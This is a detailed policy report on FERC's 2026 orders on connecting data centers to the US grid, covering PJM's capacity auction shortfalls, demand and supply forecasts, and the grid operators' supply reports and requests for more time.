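Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Inside Climate News that nobody can reliably forecast which data centers will open, and that storage near them could serve some of the demand in place of long-distance lines. Storage owners can also add batteries in stages as demand appears, whereas a transmission line is useless until it is finished. But batteries that run for a few hours can't replace a line that a data center needs all day.

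In a spring 2026 filing, Public Citizen asked FERC to reconsider its dismissal of a request from PJM's independent market monitor to let PJM pause new data center connections until the region had enough transmission and generating capacity. Public Citizen's *FERC Must Reconsider Risks Posed by Data Centers to Power Grids* also called for federal reliability standards for data centers, including forced curtailment, and warned that Wright's proposal would threaten state authority. The June orders addressed the concern about state authority but did not include a pause.

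### The regions FERC left out

The June orders give no new protection to the roughly one-third of Americans who live in areas without a regional grid operator. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, criticized the agency for "punting on the tougher jurisdictional questions", Construction Dive reported. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, who otherwise praised the orders, wished FERC had included these areas because they "typically suffer from the worst transmission and interconnection practices". Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies also wanted some action there but acknowledged that the legal framework is different.

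In most of these areas, one company owns the power plants and the lines and sells retail customers power and delivery together. A FERC order on how these companies connect their retail customers could have revived the dispute over authority that the June orders avoided.

In these areas, fewer utilities share the cost of each other's lines, so a data center is more likely to raise bills for its own utility's customers than for customers in the next state. The state commission regulates those bills and can protect households with a strong tariff. But it needs to know which upgrades the data center caused, and the lack of transparency in these areas makes that harder to find out. Cooperatives and municipal utilities that buy transmission from the large company could still face higher wholesale charges, because a state tariff for that company's retail customers doesn't cover them.

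FERC encouraged transmission owners in these areas to propose their own rules. A utility might do so to attract data centers or to make its contracts easier to defend. It has less reason to publish the cost of its upgrades or to offer services that reduce the need for new lines, since it earns a return on building them. Analysts told Daly and Levy that FERC could eventually pressure these utilities. Swett wrote that the June orders do not rule out further action outside the six regions, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026).

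The main Texas grid, which serves most of the state, is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. On the day of FERC's vote, the state's utility commission approved a temporary process for studying eligible grid-connection requests of 75 MW or more in batches, which it hoped would avoid the delays of studying them one at a time.

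## The objection that faster connections add no power plants

The main criticism of the June orders, which appeared in the press within days of the vote, was that data centers would connect and start drawing power sooner, but FERC had not ordered anyone to build plants to supply it. Begeek's *L’IA bouscule un réseau électrique déjà dépassé* (2026), an article on a French technology site, compares the orders to speeding up entry onto a motorway that is already full.

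Others had used much the same image on the day of the vote. TechCrunch ran a headline about a "government-mandated fast lane to the grid". Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web article *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections* that the electricity to fill the fast lane was "another matter". Begeek and Stan both guessed that the alternative transmission technologies in the orders meant solid-state transformers and superconducting lines, though FERC's PJM order mostly covers more ordinary equipment. The two articles probably draw on the same early coverage, so they amount to one argument.

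Daly and Levy made the point more carefully in their own reporting for the Associated Press. They wrote that FERC's order "can do little" about tightening power supplies, which were already raising bills in some areas and prompting warnings of blackouts, because developers were building data centers faster than power plants.

Begeek and Stan both contrasted the orders with the Trump administration's agreement to pay the developer Invenergy $765 million to give up offshore wind leases near California, Maine and New York. Stan dated the agreement to the day of FERC's vote, and Begeek to the day before. One of the canceled projects could have reached 2.4 gigawatts (GW). Invenergy said it would spend the money on gas plants in the Midwest and geothermal projects in the West, according to Begeek. A lease only gives a developer the right to plan a wind farm, which still needs permits, a buyer for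 its power and years of construction. The cancellations therefore probably reduce supply in the 2030s more than in the next few years. FERC also does not control offshore leases.

### What a shortage of power plants means

Grid planners want more capacity than they expect to need because some plants always break down. The reserve margin is this extra capacity as a percentage of expected peak demand. For example, a hypothetical region with an expected peak demand of 100 GW and a target margin of 15 percent needs 115 GW of plants and has exactly that much.

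Data centers with a combined demand of 5 GW now connect with firm service. This raises the peak to 105 GW and the requirement to 120.75 GW, so the region is 5.75 GW short. The shortfall is larger than the new demand because the region must also hold reserves for that demand.

The region's 115 GW of plants can still serve 105 GW of demand, so there are no immediate blackouts. But if 12 GW of plants fail on the hottest afternoon, 103 GW remain, and the region has to cut off 2 GW of customers. Before the data centers arrived, it would have had 3 GW to spare after the same failures.

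If the data centers reliably stop drawing power at the peak, the requirement stays at 115 GW and there is no shortfall. The region has enough plants for 100 GW of total demand, so the data centers must cut back whenever everyone else uses more than 95 GW, which can be more than one hour a year. When everyone else uses 97 GW, for example, the data centers can still use 3 GW. They would have to cut back little in a region whose demand peaks briefly on a few summer afternoons, and much more in one with long cold spells. They may also have to cut back in spring or autumn, when many plants close for maintenance.

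PJM has a lot of unused capacity outside its peak hours. Customers used 404,710 gigawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 93 GW, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor. Langbein (2025) told PJM's members in *27/28 BRA Results* that PJM is planning for a peak of almost 165 GW in the year from June 2027. The objection therefore applies to a limited number of hours, but those hours determine how many plants a region needs.

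### PJM's two short auctions

In PJM's capacity auctions, power plant owners offer capacity, and customers can offer to cut their demand. PJM counts each plant at less than its full output, depending on how reliably it performs when the grid is under the most strain.

In its December 2025 auction, PJM failed for the first time to buy enough capacity for the whole region. PJM first put the shortfall at 6,623 MW and later at 6,516 MW. Press accounts that give 6.6 GW, such as Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025), use the first figure. The next auction, a month after FERC's June orders, fell short by slightly more. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

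| | December 2025 auction | July 2026 auction |
|---|---|---|
| Year covered | June 2027 to May 2028 | June 2028 to May 2029 |
| Capacity required | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Shortfall | 6,516 MW | 6,831 MW |
| Reserve margin (target: 20%) | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| New, expanded and reactivated plants | 774 MW | 525 MW |
| Price per MW per day | $333.44 | $325.00 |

If PJM meets its target, shortages should force it to cut off customers on only about one day in ten years. PJM (2026) wrote in its July announcement that if it misses the target, it might still be able to serve everyone, but would run the system with smaller reserves and more risk.

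Large loads account for much of the deterioration. PJM's forecast of peak demand for the December auction was 5,250 MW higher than for the previous auction, according to Langbein, who named large loads as a cause. The forecast rose by about another 1,375 MW for the July auction, mostly because of large loads.

PJM bought 3,733 MW more capacity in July than in December, but most of the increase came from a change in how PJM rates the reliability of existing plants and from owners offering capacity they had held back. New and expanded plants supplied only 525 MW, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

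The low figure doesn't prove that high prices fail to attract new plants. PJM held the July auction about 23 months before the year it covers, instead of the usual three years or more, so developers had little time to build. A price cap approved by FERC also limited what new plants could earn. Lifting the cap would have helped only a little in the short run, because PJM turned down just 1,277 MW of the capacity offered. The cap had excluded about 810 MW in the December auction, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*. PJM acknowledges, however, that a cap can discourage investment over time.

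Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy thought the result showed that the current market design doesn't bring in new capacity or encourage customers to cut demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM responded with a plan for an emergency purchase outside its normal auctions. It told FERC that data center demand in the region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, and that the purchase would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM scheduled its next regular auction for December 2026.

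### How much demand is coming

Begeek wrote that data center demand in the United States would almost triple by 2035. That matches a December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast, which *Data center power demand to triple by 2035* (Gülen, 2025) describes as a rise from 40 GW to 106 GW. BloombergNEF had raised its forecast by the summer. Utility Dive reported that the newer base case is 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, the latter about four times the 47 GW installed at the end of 2025.

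Speculative projects inflate such forecasts, and people often dismiss the forecasts for that reason. But installed capacity in 2025 was 16 percent above BloombergNEF's previous forecast. The highest and lowest forecasts by different firms for 2030 differ by about 100 GW, and S&P's exceeds 180 GW.

Research institutes usually estimate data centers' share of all US electricity. The range in the table reflects different scenarios for how quickly companies build.

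| Source | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) | |
| EPRI | 9% to 17% | |
| Rhodium Group | 10%, or 14% with high growth | 12%, or 18% with high growth |

These estimates come from Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026). EPRI puts the current share at 4 to 5 percent. Daly and Levy had reported, based on EPRI data, that the share could triple by 2035. In EPRI's highest scenario, it more than triples by 2030.

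These figures can't be converted directly into the number of power plants needed. BloombergNEF counts the capacity of the data centers, whereas EPRI's range of 45 to 94 GW for 2030 appears to be the average power they draw over the year. Few data centers run at full capacity when they open, and some will have their own generators or use less power when demand on the grid peaks. For these reasons, EPRI (2026) advises planners to treat announced capacity as "a pipeline indicator rather than a near-term peak forecast".

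### How much supply is coming

Bank of America analysts estimated that the country could need over 230 GW of new plants within five years and expected regulated utilities to build about 93 GW of that, Utility Dive reported. Independent companies also build plants. Developers of all kinds added 53 GW in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Even at the 2025 pace, they would add 265 GW in five years.

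The total is less reassuring because solar, batteries and wind make up 93 percent of the planned additions for 2026. A solar farm produces nothing on a winter evening, and a battery that runs for four hours can't cover a two-day cold spell. The country may therefore build enough total capacity and still run short of electricity at such times.

New plants also have to wait for a connection. Begeek correctly noted that the queue of proposed plants exceeded the entire existing fleet at the end of 2023, when Berkeley Lab counted about 2,598 GW of active requests and the fleet was roughly 1,300 GW. The queue had shrunk to 2,061 GW by the end of 2025, according to newer Berkeley Lab data reported by the American Public Power Association. Counts for June 2026 range from 1,740 GW (S&P Global, 2026) to 1,919 GW (*Queues Are Healing*, Interconnection.fyi, 2026). The queue is still larger than the fleet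 by all of these counts.

A queue can shrink because plants open or because developers withdraw their requests. Withdrawals accounted for most of the decline in 2025, when developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests, about 14 times the capacity that came into service that year. Many of the withdrawn projects were probably speculative, and removing them speeds up studies for the rest without adding any power.

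Berkeley Lab's records show that 13 percent of the capacity developers proposed between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Even among projects with a signed connection agreement, more than 40 percent later dropped out. A typical plant took well over three years to get an agreement and more than five to start operating.

More encouragingly, the grid operators for California, Texas, the central states and the Midwest all signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. The capacity of proposed gas plants, which can run in a cold spell if they have fuel, grew by 86 percent to 253 GW. But only 18 percent of that capacity, about 46 GW, had even a draft agreement.

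### What the price figures measure

Begeek's article says wholesale electricity prices rose 267 percent over five years in some regions. The figure comes from a Bloomberg analysis of tens of thousands of locations, and Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) shows that it was the top of the range for places close to data centers. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic and cheap gas had pushed prices unusually low. Most customers saw much smaller increases. Average retail prices across the country rose 2.5 percent after inflation in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab research cited in E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

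PJM's own costs are better evidence. Monitoring Analytics found that the cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 50.3 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Capacity charges tripled, from a low base, and energy prices rose 47.7 percent. By the monitor's figures, energy accounted for about three-fifths of the increase, capacity for about a third, and transmission for very little.

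Data centers caused only part of this 50 percent increase, since fuel costs and weather also move energy prices. The monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of PJM's wholesale price, to existing and forecast data centers through their effect on capacity charges, according to Utility Dive. That figure excludes their effect on energy and transmission prices, so the full amount is probably higher.

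The effect on capacity charges is nonetheless large. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions. Some of that money pays for reserves to serve data centers that don't exist yet and may never open.

NVIDIA's argument about spreading fixed costs can hold for power lines with spare capacity, but it doesn't apply to capacity charges when the region has too few power plants to meet demand in the hours when supply is tightest.

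### Cutting demand for the right reason

FERC's request for new services for flexible loads is the strongest answer to the objection. In the hypothetical region, 5 GW of data centers that reliably stop drawing grid power at peak demand require no new plants. Whether they count as stopping depends on the reasons the grid operator is allowed to cut their power.

On a July afternoon, the only line into an area with a 300 MW data center is overloaded, while power plants elsewhere in the region stand idle. The operator curtails the data center, which ends the overload. On a January morning, the line has plenty of room, but frozen equipment has stopped several gas plants and the whole region is short of power. If the data center's contract allows curtailment only when lines are constrained, the operator can't cut the data center's power before anyone else's and has to spread the shortage across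 all customers, including households.

A planner who knows this has to buy capacity for the data center as if it had firm service. In the invented region, 5 GW of such contracts would leave the shortfall in power plant capacity unchanged at 5.75 GW. The contracts would still be worth having, because the data centers could start before new lines were finished.

Conversely, a data center that promises to cut its demand with two hours' notice can help in a regional shortage, which operators often see coming, but it can't protect a line that will overheat in ten minutes. Only a data center that draws power through the overloaded line can relieve it, whereas a cut almost anywhere in the region can help in a general shortage of generation.

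On paper, PJM's new non-firm services cover both cases. FERC's wider proposal for flexible loads leaves each grid operator to specify when it would cut their power. In *Large Load Reform*, a CSIS analysis published in July, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist found few comparable services outside PJM and SPP.

Another weakness of interim service is that it becomes ordinary firm service when the transmission owner finishes the line upgrades, whether or not anyone has built a power plant in the meantime. PJM must then cover the data center's demand at the peak. Interim service only gives developers more time to add generation, so its value to the region's power supply depends on what they build in those years.

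All of this assumes that an operator can enforce the cuts. PJM later proposed a broader plan for curtailing new data centers, but FERC rejected most of it in October.

### Plants that come with the data center

Co-location answers the objection only if the plant is new. If 5 GW of data centers in the hypothetical region take over 5 GW of existing plants, everyone else still needs 115 GW but has only 110 GW left. That 5 GW shortage leaves the region almost as badly off as if the data centers had connected to the grid.

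With 5 GW of new plants, the region has 120 GW of capacity. That is still 0.75 GW below the requirement if the data centers expect the grid to supply them whenever their own plants fail. If they agree to shut down instead, there is no shortfall. A data center owner who wants firm backup from the grid therefore needs to bring, or pay for, somewhat more capacity than the data center uses.

Developers do plan to build power plants. Majkut and colleagues report that the research firm Halcyon has identified 28 GW of gas plants under development on data centers' own sites, and that SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, expects companies to build more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power. They caution that many of the gas plants may never be finished. Begeek described on-site power as a choice developers often make in desperation, because it costs more and is harder to run than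 a grid connection.

Joint studies of a new plant and a new data center could also help by reducing the years a plant waits for a connection agreement. SPP already conducts such studies. Majkut and colleagues judged that the operators in New York and New England had no specific procedure for them, and that PJM and the operators in the Midwest and California had incomplete ones. Across FERC's five categories, they found that the six operators' existing rules plausibly met the guidelines in only 6 of 30 cases.

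The orders may also widen the gap between the time it takes to connect a data center and the time it takes to build a power plant. *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, estimates that a data center of 200 MW or more now waits at least five years for grid power, and predicts that the orders will shorten this considerably. If the wait fell to two years while a new plant still took five, a region could have extra demand for three years before the matching supply arrived. Joint studies would narrow that gap only for plants near large loads.

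### Turbines, transformers and lines

Even a plant with a signed agreement needs equipment. Daly and Levy listed gas turbines, transformers and skilled labor among the bottlenecks slowing data center construction. Analysts told E&E News that the cost of gas turbines, wind turbines and grid equipment had risen just as the new demand arrived.

These shortages weaken several of the replies. A gas plant beside a data center needs a turbine that a utility could have used to serve all its customers. If turbine factories are full, on-site generation changes who gets the next turbine but adds little to the national total. Large transformers are an even tighter constraint because power plants, substation upgrades and data centers all need them. Faster connection studies may add buyers to the waiting list before manufacturers can expand.

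Flexible services and better use of existing lines are less affected by this problem. A data center that can pause its computing for an hour doesn't need a turbine, though one that switches to batteries or generators needs that equipment. Solar farms and batteries don't need gas turbines either, which is one reason they make up so much of the capacity due in 2026.

Transmission lines also affect supply, because they let one area use another's spare plants. According to PJM's report on the July auction, late transmission upgrades significantly affected import limits for the Dominion zone in Virginia, much of Maryland and the wider Mid-Atlantic area. Every part of PJM still paid the same price, because the whole region was short and no area had surplus capacity to send to another. New lines within PJM would have made local shortages less likely, but they could not have closed a gap of 6,831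 MW. Owners of plants in neighboring regions offered only about 1,200 MW at full rated output, down from more than 5,700 MW in the auction for 2018–19.

### What FERC can do about supply

The objection is right about the June orders, which make it easier to connect demand but directly help only power plants near large loads. It is less convincing as a criticism of FERC in general, because FERC has more influence over supply than the motorway comparison suggests. FERC regulates how plants connect to the transmission system and approves the rules of PJM's capacity auctions, including the price cap and any emergency purchase.

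FERC dealt with the wider shortage through the operators' 30-day reports on generation, which began to arrive in July. The American Action Forum presents these reports as a central part of the orders. Begeek described them as a count of the operators' remaining spare capacity, though FERC had asked for plans. The reports can show regulators that a region is heading for a shortage, but operators did not have to delay data centers based on what they reported.

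## July to September 2026: the grid operators' supply reports and requests for more time

By 20 July 2026, each of the six grid operators had to tell FERC how it would find enough power plants for new data centers. The operators in California and New England reported comfortable supplies, New York's reported a possible shortage in the 2030s, and PJM was preparing to buy new capacity outside its normal auctions. Most of the plans still needed months of negotiation and FERC's approval. In August, FERC gave at least five of the operators three more months to answer the main part of the June orders, which covers how large loads connect to the grid.

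### Six supply outlooks

The law firm Day Pitney (2026) compared the six reports in a memo for participants in New England's power market. It concluded that every operator considered its markets and processes sufficient for the near term but wanted new tools for large loads. That conclusion is too generous to PJM, whose December auction had already fallen about 6,500 MW short. PJM itself told FERC that new demand was outpacing new capacity.

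The entries for SPP, MISO and New York in this table come from a summary by the legal blog Climate Solutions Law (2026), and the others from the operators' own reports.

| Operator | Supply outlook | Main measures | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | New demand outpacing new capacity; no forecast or reserve margin given | Emergency purchase of capacity; curtailing large loads that lack their own supply | Redesign of the capacity market, with a filing in 2027 |
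| SPP | 17.1% reserve margin in its eastern area for summer 2026 | Curtailable service for large loads; 13.3 GW of plants on a fast track | Details of how large loads must reduce their draw |
| MISO | Adequate for now | Fast path for plants beside large loads; parallel study of load and generation | Both measures still to be filed |
| New York | Possible shortfall of more than 1.8 GW from 2033 | Faster studies for plants the state needs | Whether large loads must cover shortages they cause; filing around March 2027 |
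| California | Surplus of more than 2.5 GW | Purchases of new capacity ordered by the state | Finishing plants and lines on time |
| New England | Healthy margins and few large loads | New large loads bring their own new generation | Detailed rules, due in 2027 |

The outlooks are hard to compare because SPP's covers a single summer and New York's covers the next decade. Each also depends on how many planned data centers its forecast includes.

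### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) describes a great deal of work in progress. It includes the proposals and dates FERC requested but no demand forecast, so readers cannot tell whether the proposals would be enough to meet demand.

The main proposal was the emergency purchase, which PJM calls a reliability backstop procurement. PJM's normal auction commits a plant to supply capacity for one year at a time, a weak basis for a loan on a plant that will run for decades. In the backstop, PJM would separately settle the price, quantity, contract length and who pays.

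At the July auction's price of $325 per MW per day, a new gas plant that PJM counted as 500 MW of capacity would earn about $59 million for the one year the auction covers. A 15-year contract at the same price would guarantee about $890 million, and a bank could lend against that. But customers would owe the $59 million every year even if the expected data centers never opened. Maryland's consumer advocate warned of this risk when it objected to 15 years of costs based on uncertain forecasts.

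PJM paired the purchase with a second plan, for the years when demand grows faster than supply. All large loads could connect, but those that did not bring enough supply to cover their own needs might have to draw less power from the grid before PJM curtailed other customers. PJM's board combined the two plans because they affect each other. A data center that faces curtailment has a reason to pay for new capacity, and the curtailment protects other customers until that capacity is ready.

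PJM, its market monitor and its members struggled to agree on the details, submitting 13 proposals for the purchase plan and 11 for the curtailment plan. The members held advisory votes on the proposals on 30 June, and the board made the final choice. PJM expected to file the purchase plan around 31 July and the curtailment plan around 7 August. It filed both, and in October FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

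PJM was also working on a way for large loads to connect before the lines they need are finished. Utilities would guarantee by contract that these customers could reduce their demand. PJM would have to decide whether to divide cuts in demand among them by how much each contributes to an overloaded line or by how much each adds to the region's capacity shortfall. PJM gave no date for this work and was considering whether to include it in its answer to the June order.

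### Faster studies and a new market for PJM

PJM had made more progress on connecting power plants. FERC had accepted four of its proposals since early 2025, most recently on 9 June. The June proposal lets PJM study up to ten large new or expanded plants a year on a separate fast track. The other three let a new plant take over the grid rights of a retiring one, let developers use spare capacity at existing connections, and added a one-time group of plants to the queue.

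PJM had also received 829 applications in its latest round, for about 212,000 MW of new capacity, roughly 31 times the shortfall in the July auction. If those projects succeeded at the 13 percent rate Berkeley Lab found for older projects nationwide, about 28,000 MW would be built. Much of that would count for less than its full capacity at peak demand or come online after the 2028–29 shortage.

For the longer term, PJM was considering three ways to redesign its market. The first would keep the capacity market but require suppliers to cover most of their customers' demand through long-term commitments. The second would let parts of the region choose different standards of reliability, and areas that bought less capacity would face shortages first, under rules agreed in advance. The third would have plants earn more of their income from selling power, particularly when supply is tight, and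 less from capacity payments.

All three changes have drawbacks. Long-term commitments leave customers with the bill if demand is lower than expected, and higher prices in hours when supply is tight can make bills less predictable. Different standards might appeal to a state that doesn't want to pay for its neighbors' data centers, but its residents would have to accept more frequent outages. PJM expected to file in 2027, so none of these changes could help much with the shortages already apparent in its auctions.

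### Why California was less worried

In its *Informational Report* (2026), CAISO, the California grid operator, is the most confident of the six about how to get plants built. Developers had added nearly 36,000 MW of generation and storage to serve its customers since 2020. Data center demand was forecast to grow 1,800 MW by 2030 and 4,900 MW by 2040, while CAISO had a surplus of more than 2,500 MW in 2026. Demand and wholesale costs both fell in 2025.

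The main difference from PJM is that California's utility commission orders the companies that sell power to customers to buy new capacity. It has ordered 24,800 MW for 2021 to 2032, including 6,000 MW added in February 2026 to cover expected growth, partly from data centers. Its orders called for 14,800 MW by 2026, and more than 22,000 MW came online. CAISO notes that some of those plants served other customers or would not have counted toward the orders. This is still good evidence that a regulator with authority over supply, which FERC lacks, can get plants built.

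California's surplus may not last. The state expects total demand to grow by 15 GW by 2035, and planners think that will require more than 74 GW of new installed capacity, partly because the new plants must also replace old ones and meet clean energy goals. PG&E alone had about 10 GW of planned data centers, twice the data center growth that the state forecasts for CAISO's whole area by 2040. State forecasters sensibly give the most weight to projects with signed agreements for electric service, but the surplus would shrink quickly if many of the less certain projects opened.

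### New England's stricter rule

ISO-NE, the New England operator, reported in its *Informational Report* (2026) that demand had been flat or falling for a decade and that large loads had not yet arrived. It nonetheless proposed the strictest rule in any of the reports, a "bring your own new generation" requirement for new large loads. ISO-NE would leave those loads out of the forecast that determines how much capacity its market buys.

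The second part is meant to protect other customers' bills. Extra demand in the forecast can raise the price of all capacity, as it did in PJM. If ISO-NE leaves a data center out of the forecast, the capacity market doesn't cover it, and its owner has to arrange a supply.

This comes closer than anything in the June orders to solving the shortage of power plants, since it requires new demand to come with new supply. It would not fully protect customers from higher energy prices, because a data center whose plant breaks down may still buy power from the grid when supplies are tight. ISO-NE also acknowledged that permits and equipment shortages could delay new plants. While a data center waits, it could use a curtailable service similar to SPP's.

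ISO-NE planned to give notice of both requirements in its November filing and to file the detailed rules in 2027. A developer that signed a contract between the two filings would know that it needed new generation, but not how ISO-NE would match the plant's output to the data center's demand. The plan may also face legal trouble, because FERC objected in October to PJM's proposal to treat large loads differently if they lacked matching new generation.

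ISO-NE was otherwise content to rely on its markets. It cited analysis showing that a new gas plant's total market income was approaching the cost of building one. That is a good sign for new supply, but the income is high because New England's power prices are among the highest in the country.

### SPP's margin and two emergency orders

SPP told FERC that its existing measures were enough and that it needed no immediate overhaul. All 65 utilities and other suppliers responsible for meeting demand had satisfied their summer capacity requirements. SPP was still refining its curtailable service, including how quickly a large load must reduce its draw.

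On 20 July, the day the supply reports were due, the Energy Department (DOE) issued an emergency order for SPP at SPP's request. According to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the order directed SPP to run specified plants and allowed it to call on backup generators as a last resort. It lasted through the next day. DOE issued a second order on 26 July, which ran until 3 August.

An operator may ask for such powers as a precaution, so the orders don't prove that SPP has too few plants. But they suggest that a grid can have a difficult week even when its reported margin is comfortable, and large new loads would leave less spare capacity.

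SPP's *Third Quarter RTO Update* (2026), a presentation to Missouri regulators, lists 13,278 MW of power plant projects on its fast track. About 72 percent of that is "conventional" capacity, which excludes wind, solar and storage, so most of it should be available on a winter evening. SPP expected developers to sign connection agreements in September.

The same presentation gives early results from SPP's 90-day study process for large loads. Missouri had 11 requests totaling 3,871 MW. By mid-August, two requests, for 568 MW, had reached a service agreement. Another 725 MW was under study, and the remaining two-thirds was still potential or pending. This is a reasonable start, since SPP had only been able to use the process since January. SPP also said that the number of problems its next transmission plan must solve had increased fivefold.

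### MISO's fast path for plants beside data centers

MISO, whose region runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, reported that it had enough supply for now but wanted to connect power plants for large loads more quickly. It had already created an express queue for new plants and expected the first of them to start operating in 2028, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. In July it announced two further filings.

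One was for a "zero injection" agreement, under which a power plant serves a large load next to it and sends nothing to the wider grid. For example, a 400 MW plant beside a 400 MW data center would have to cut its output to 250 MW if the data center's demand fell to that level. Engineers would therefore need to study only the local effects, and MISO proposed to review such projects in 90 days.

MISO had planned to file this proposal around 31 July but filed it on 18 August, Utility Dive reported. The plant and the load must connect at the same substation and voltage. The plant can't be larger than the load, and it can't require network upgrades beyond the substation, except for protective equipment at a neighboring substation.

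Google, several utilities and two clean energy trade groups supported the plan. Google also wanted MISO to let a plant and a load connect through two substations, a common layout for large energy parks. Google had a good argument, since FERC's example in the PJM order included plants up to two substations away from the load.

The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups supported the goal but asked FERC to make MISO rework the plan. They argued that the plan could shift costs in ways that would be "difficult, if not impossible, for states to untangle", cause avoidable shortages, and give these plants a lasting advantage over those waiting in the normal queue.

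The concern about shortages is the most serious. If the data center relies on the grid when its own plant fails, MISO's other plants have to provide the backup. The size limit makes this harder to solve on site, because the plant cannot be large enough to cover both the data center and a reserve. The complaint about the queue is weaker as long as the plants send no power to the grid, since they then take no space on the lines that other projects need.

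The other filing, due around the end of September, was for a process that studies new loads and new plants together. Suppose a 500 MW data center and a 450 MW plant are planned for the same area. If engineers study them separately, they have to find ways to bring in 500 MW for the data center and send out 450 MW from the plant. If they study them together, they need to bring in only 50 MW while both are operating, and can then check separately what happens if the plant fails. The process could avoid unnecessary upgrades and would apply to more sites than the zero-injection agreement. MISO was still developing it when the parties commented on its August proposal.

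### Three more months

PJM and most of its transmission owners asked FERC for abeyance (a pause in the proceedings) on 28 July, six days before the deadline. NYISO, CAISO and SPP followed on 3 August, and ISO-NE made a joint request with its transmission owners. FERC granted PJM's and NYISO's requests on 14 August, and CAISO (2026), ISO-NE and SPP recorded approvals on the same date.

MISO had told FERC that it would request a pause. State regulators in its region expected it to file the request on 3 August and a full response on 17 November, according to the Organization of MISO States' presentation *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO EL26-70-000, June 18, 2026* (2026). Utility Dive later reported a mid-November deadline for the grid operators generally, which suggests that MISO also got its pause.

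The five operators with confirmed pauses therefore did not have to file responses on the original date, 17 August. MISO filed its zero-injection proposal a day later, but it covered only part of what FERC had asked about.

PJM said it needed more time because the June order overlapped with its separate case on co-location and it had to work out the changes together. It scheduled three meetings with its members and an advisory vote on 28 October. Large industrial customers, corporate energy buyers and the power company Constellation supported the delay.

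New York's grid operator already had its own rules for connecting loads and a system for reserving transmission that differs from FERC's standard model. It had begun working on large loads in February and planned to replace its connection rules, create firm and non-firm services, and write new rules for co-location. Its transmission owners also wanted to coordinate with state regulators so that the new federal cost rules would fit the state's decisions about who pays. Nobody filed an answer to the requests.

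Transmission owners in PJM said they had the exclusive right to propose regional rates. They planned to write the standard cost recovery agreement, along with prices for the new services and penalties for customers who exceed their limits. These companies earn a return on new lines, so they would be drafting much of the protection against paying for unnecessary ones. FERC still has to review what they file, but the consumer advocates who wanted full cost recovery would be responding to the utilities' draft.

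FERC had promised not to grant delays reflexively. Most of the applicants described their plans and gave dates, but FERC was lenient with some of them. In its New York order, FERC (2026) wrote that the operator and the transmission owners had all provided a filing date, but noted in a footnote that neither group of owners had given a date for a separate filing.

The new deadline for PJM and New York's operator was 16 November, with comments due by 16 December. If they filed new rules by the November deadline, FERC would suspend their duty to answer its detailed questions and keep the original case on hold while it considered what to do next. SPP asked for a pause through 20 November, a few days longer than the 90 days FERC had offered, and reported that FERC had agreed.

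Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute and Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies had warned that 60 days was too short, and the delay largely confirmed this. Hartman had also predicted cursory filings. The supply reports, due after only 30 days, partly fit that prediction, because they mostly described work that had started before June and several of the most important changes would not reach FERC until 2027. The operators made more progress on connection rules during the extra three months, and five had filed proposals by 19 November, according to Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

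### How much work remained

The CSIS assessment published in July also suggests that most operators could not have finished in 60 days. Majkut and colleagues checked the operators' existing rules against FERC's five categories and thought none of the six operators was likely to pass all five, though SPP came closest. At least two operators still studied large loads with general procedures not designed for such rapid growth, and only PJM and SPP had begun to implement co-location rules.

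Protection against cost shifts was the weakest category. Majkut and colleagues thought that only PJM and SPP might meet FERC's standard. That seems generous to PJM, because FERC had just made a preliminary finding that PJM's cost protections were inadequate. The assessment also gives every category equal weight, though a missing cost rule may do more harm than an incomplete study procedure. Majkut and colleagues expected years of "piecemeal modernization" rather than quick and uniform compliance.

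The rules FERC proposed in June would help to different degrees with the August complaints about individual contracts, one by Microsoft in Wisconsin and one by the developer PowerHouse Hillwood against Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. A standard cost recovery agreement would give FERC a benchmark for the Wisconsin contracts. Study deadlines would help developers whose utilities are slow to process requests, but would do less for those whose utilities finish studies on time and then insist on terms the developers cannot accept.

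## October 2026: FERC rejects most of PJM's plan for curtailing data centers

On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to some new data centers before other customers when the region ran short of supply. The plan covered data centers that had not brought enough new generating capacity to match their demand. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory, Howland reported. The decision left PJM without its main proposal for reducing data centers' power use during a regional shortage.

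PJM filed the curtailment plan on its own initiative under section 205, in docket ER26-3515, separately from the show cause proceeding that FERC opened in June. The June case, docket EL26-67, is about how large loads connect and pay for transmission, and it was still on hold when FERC ruled on the curtailment plan.

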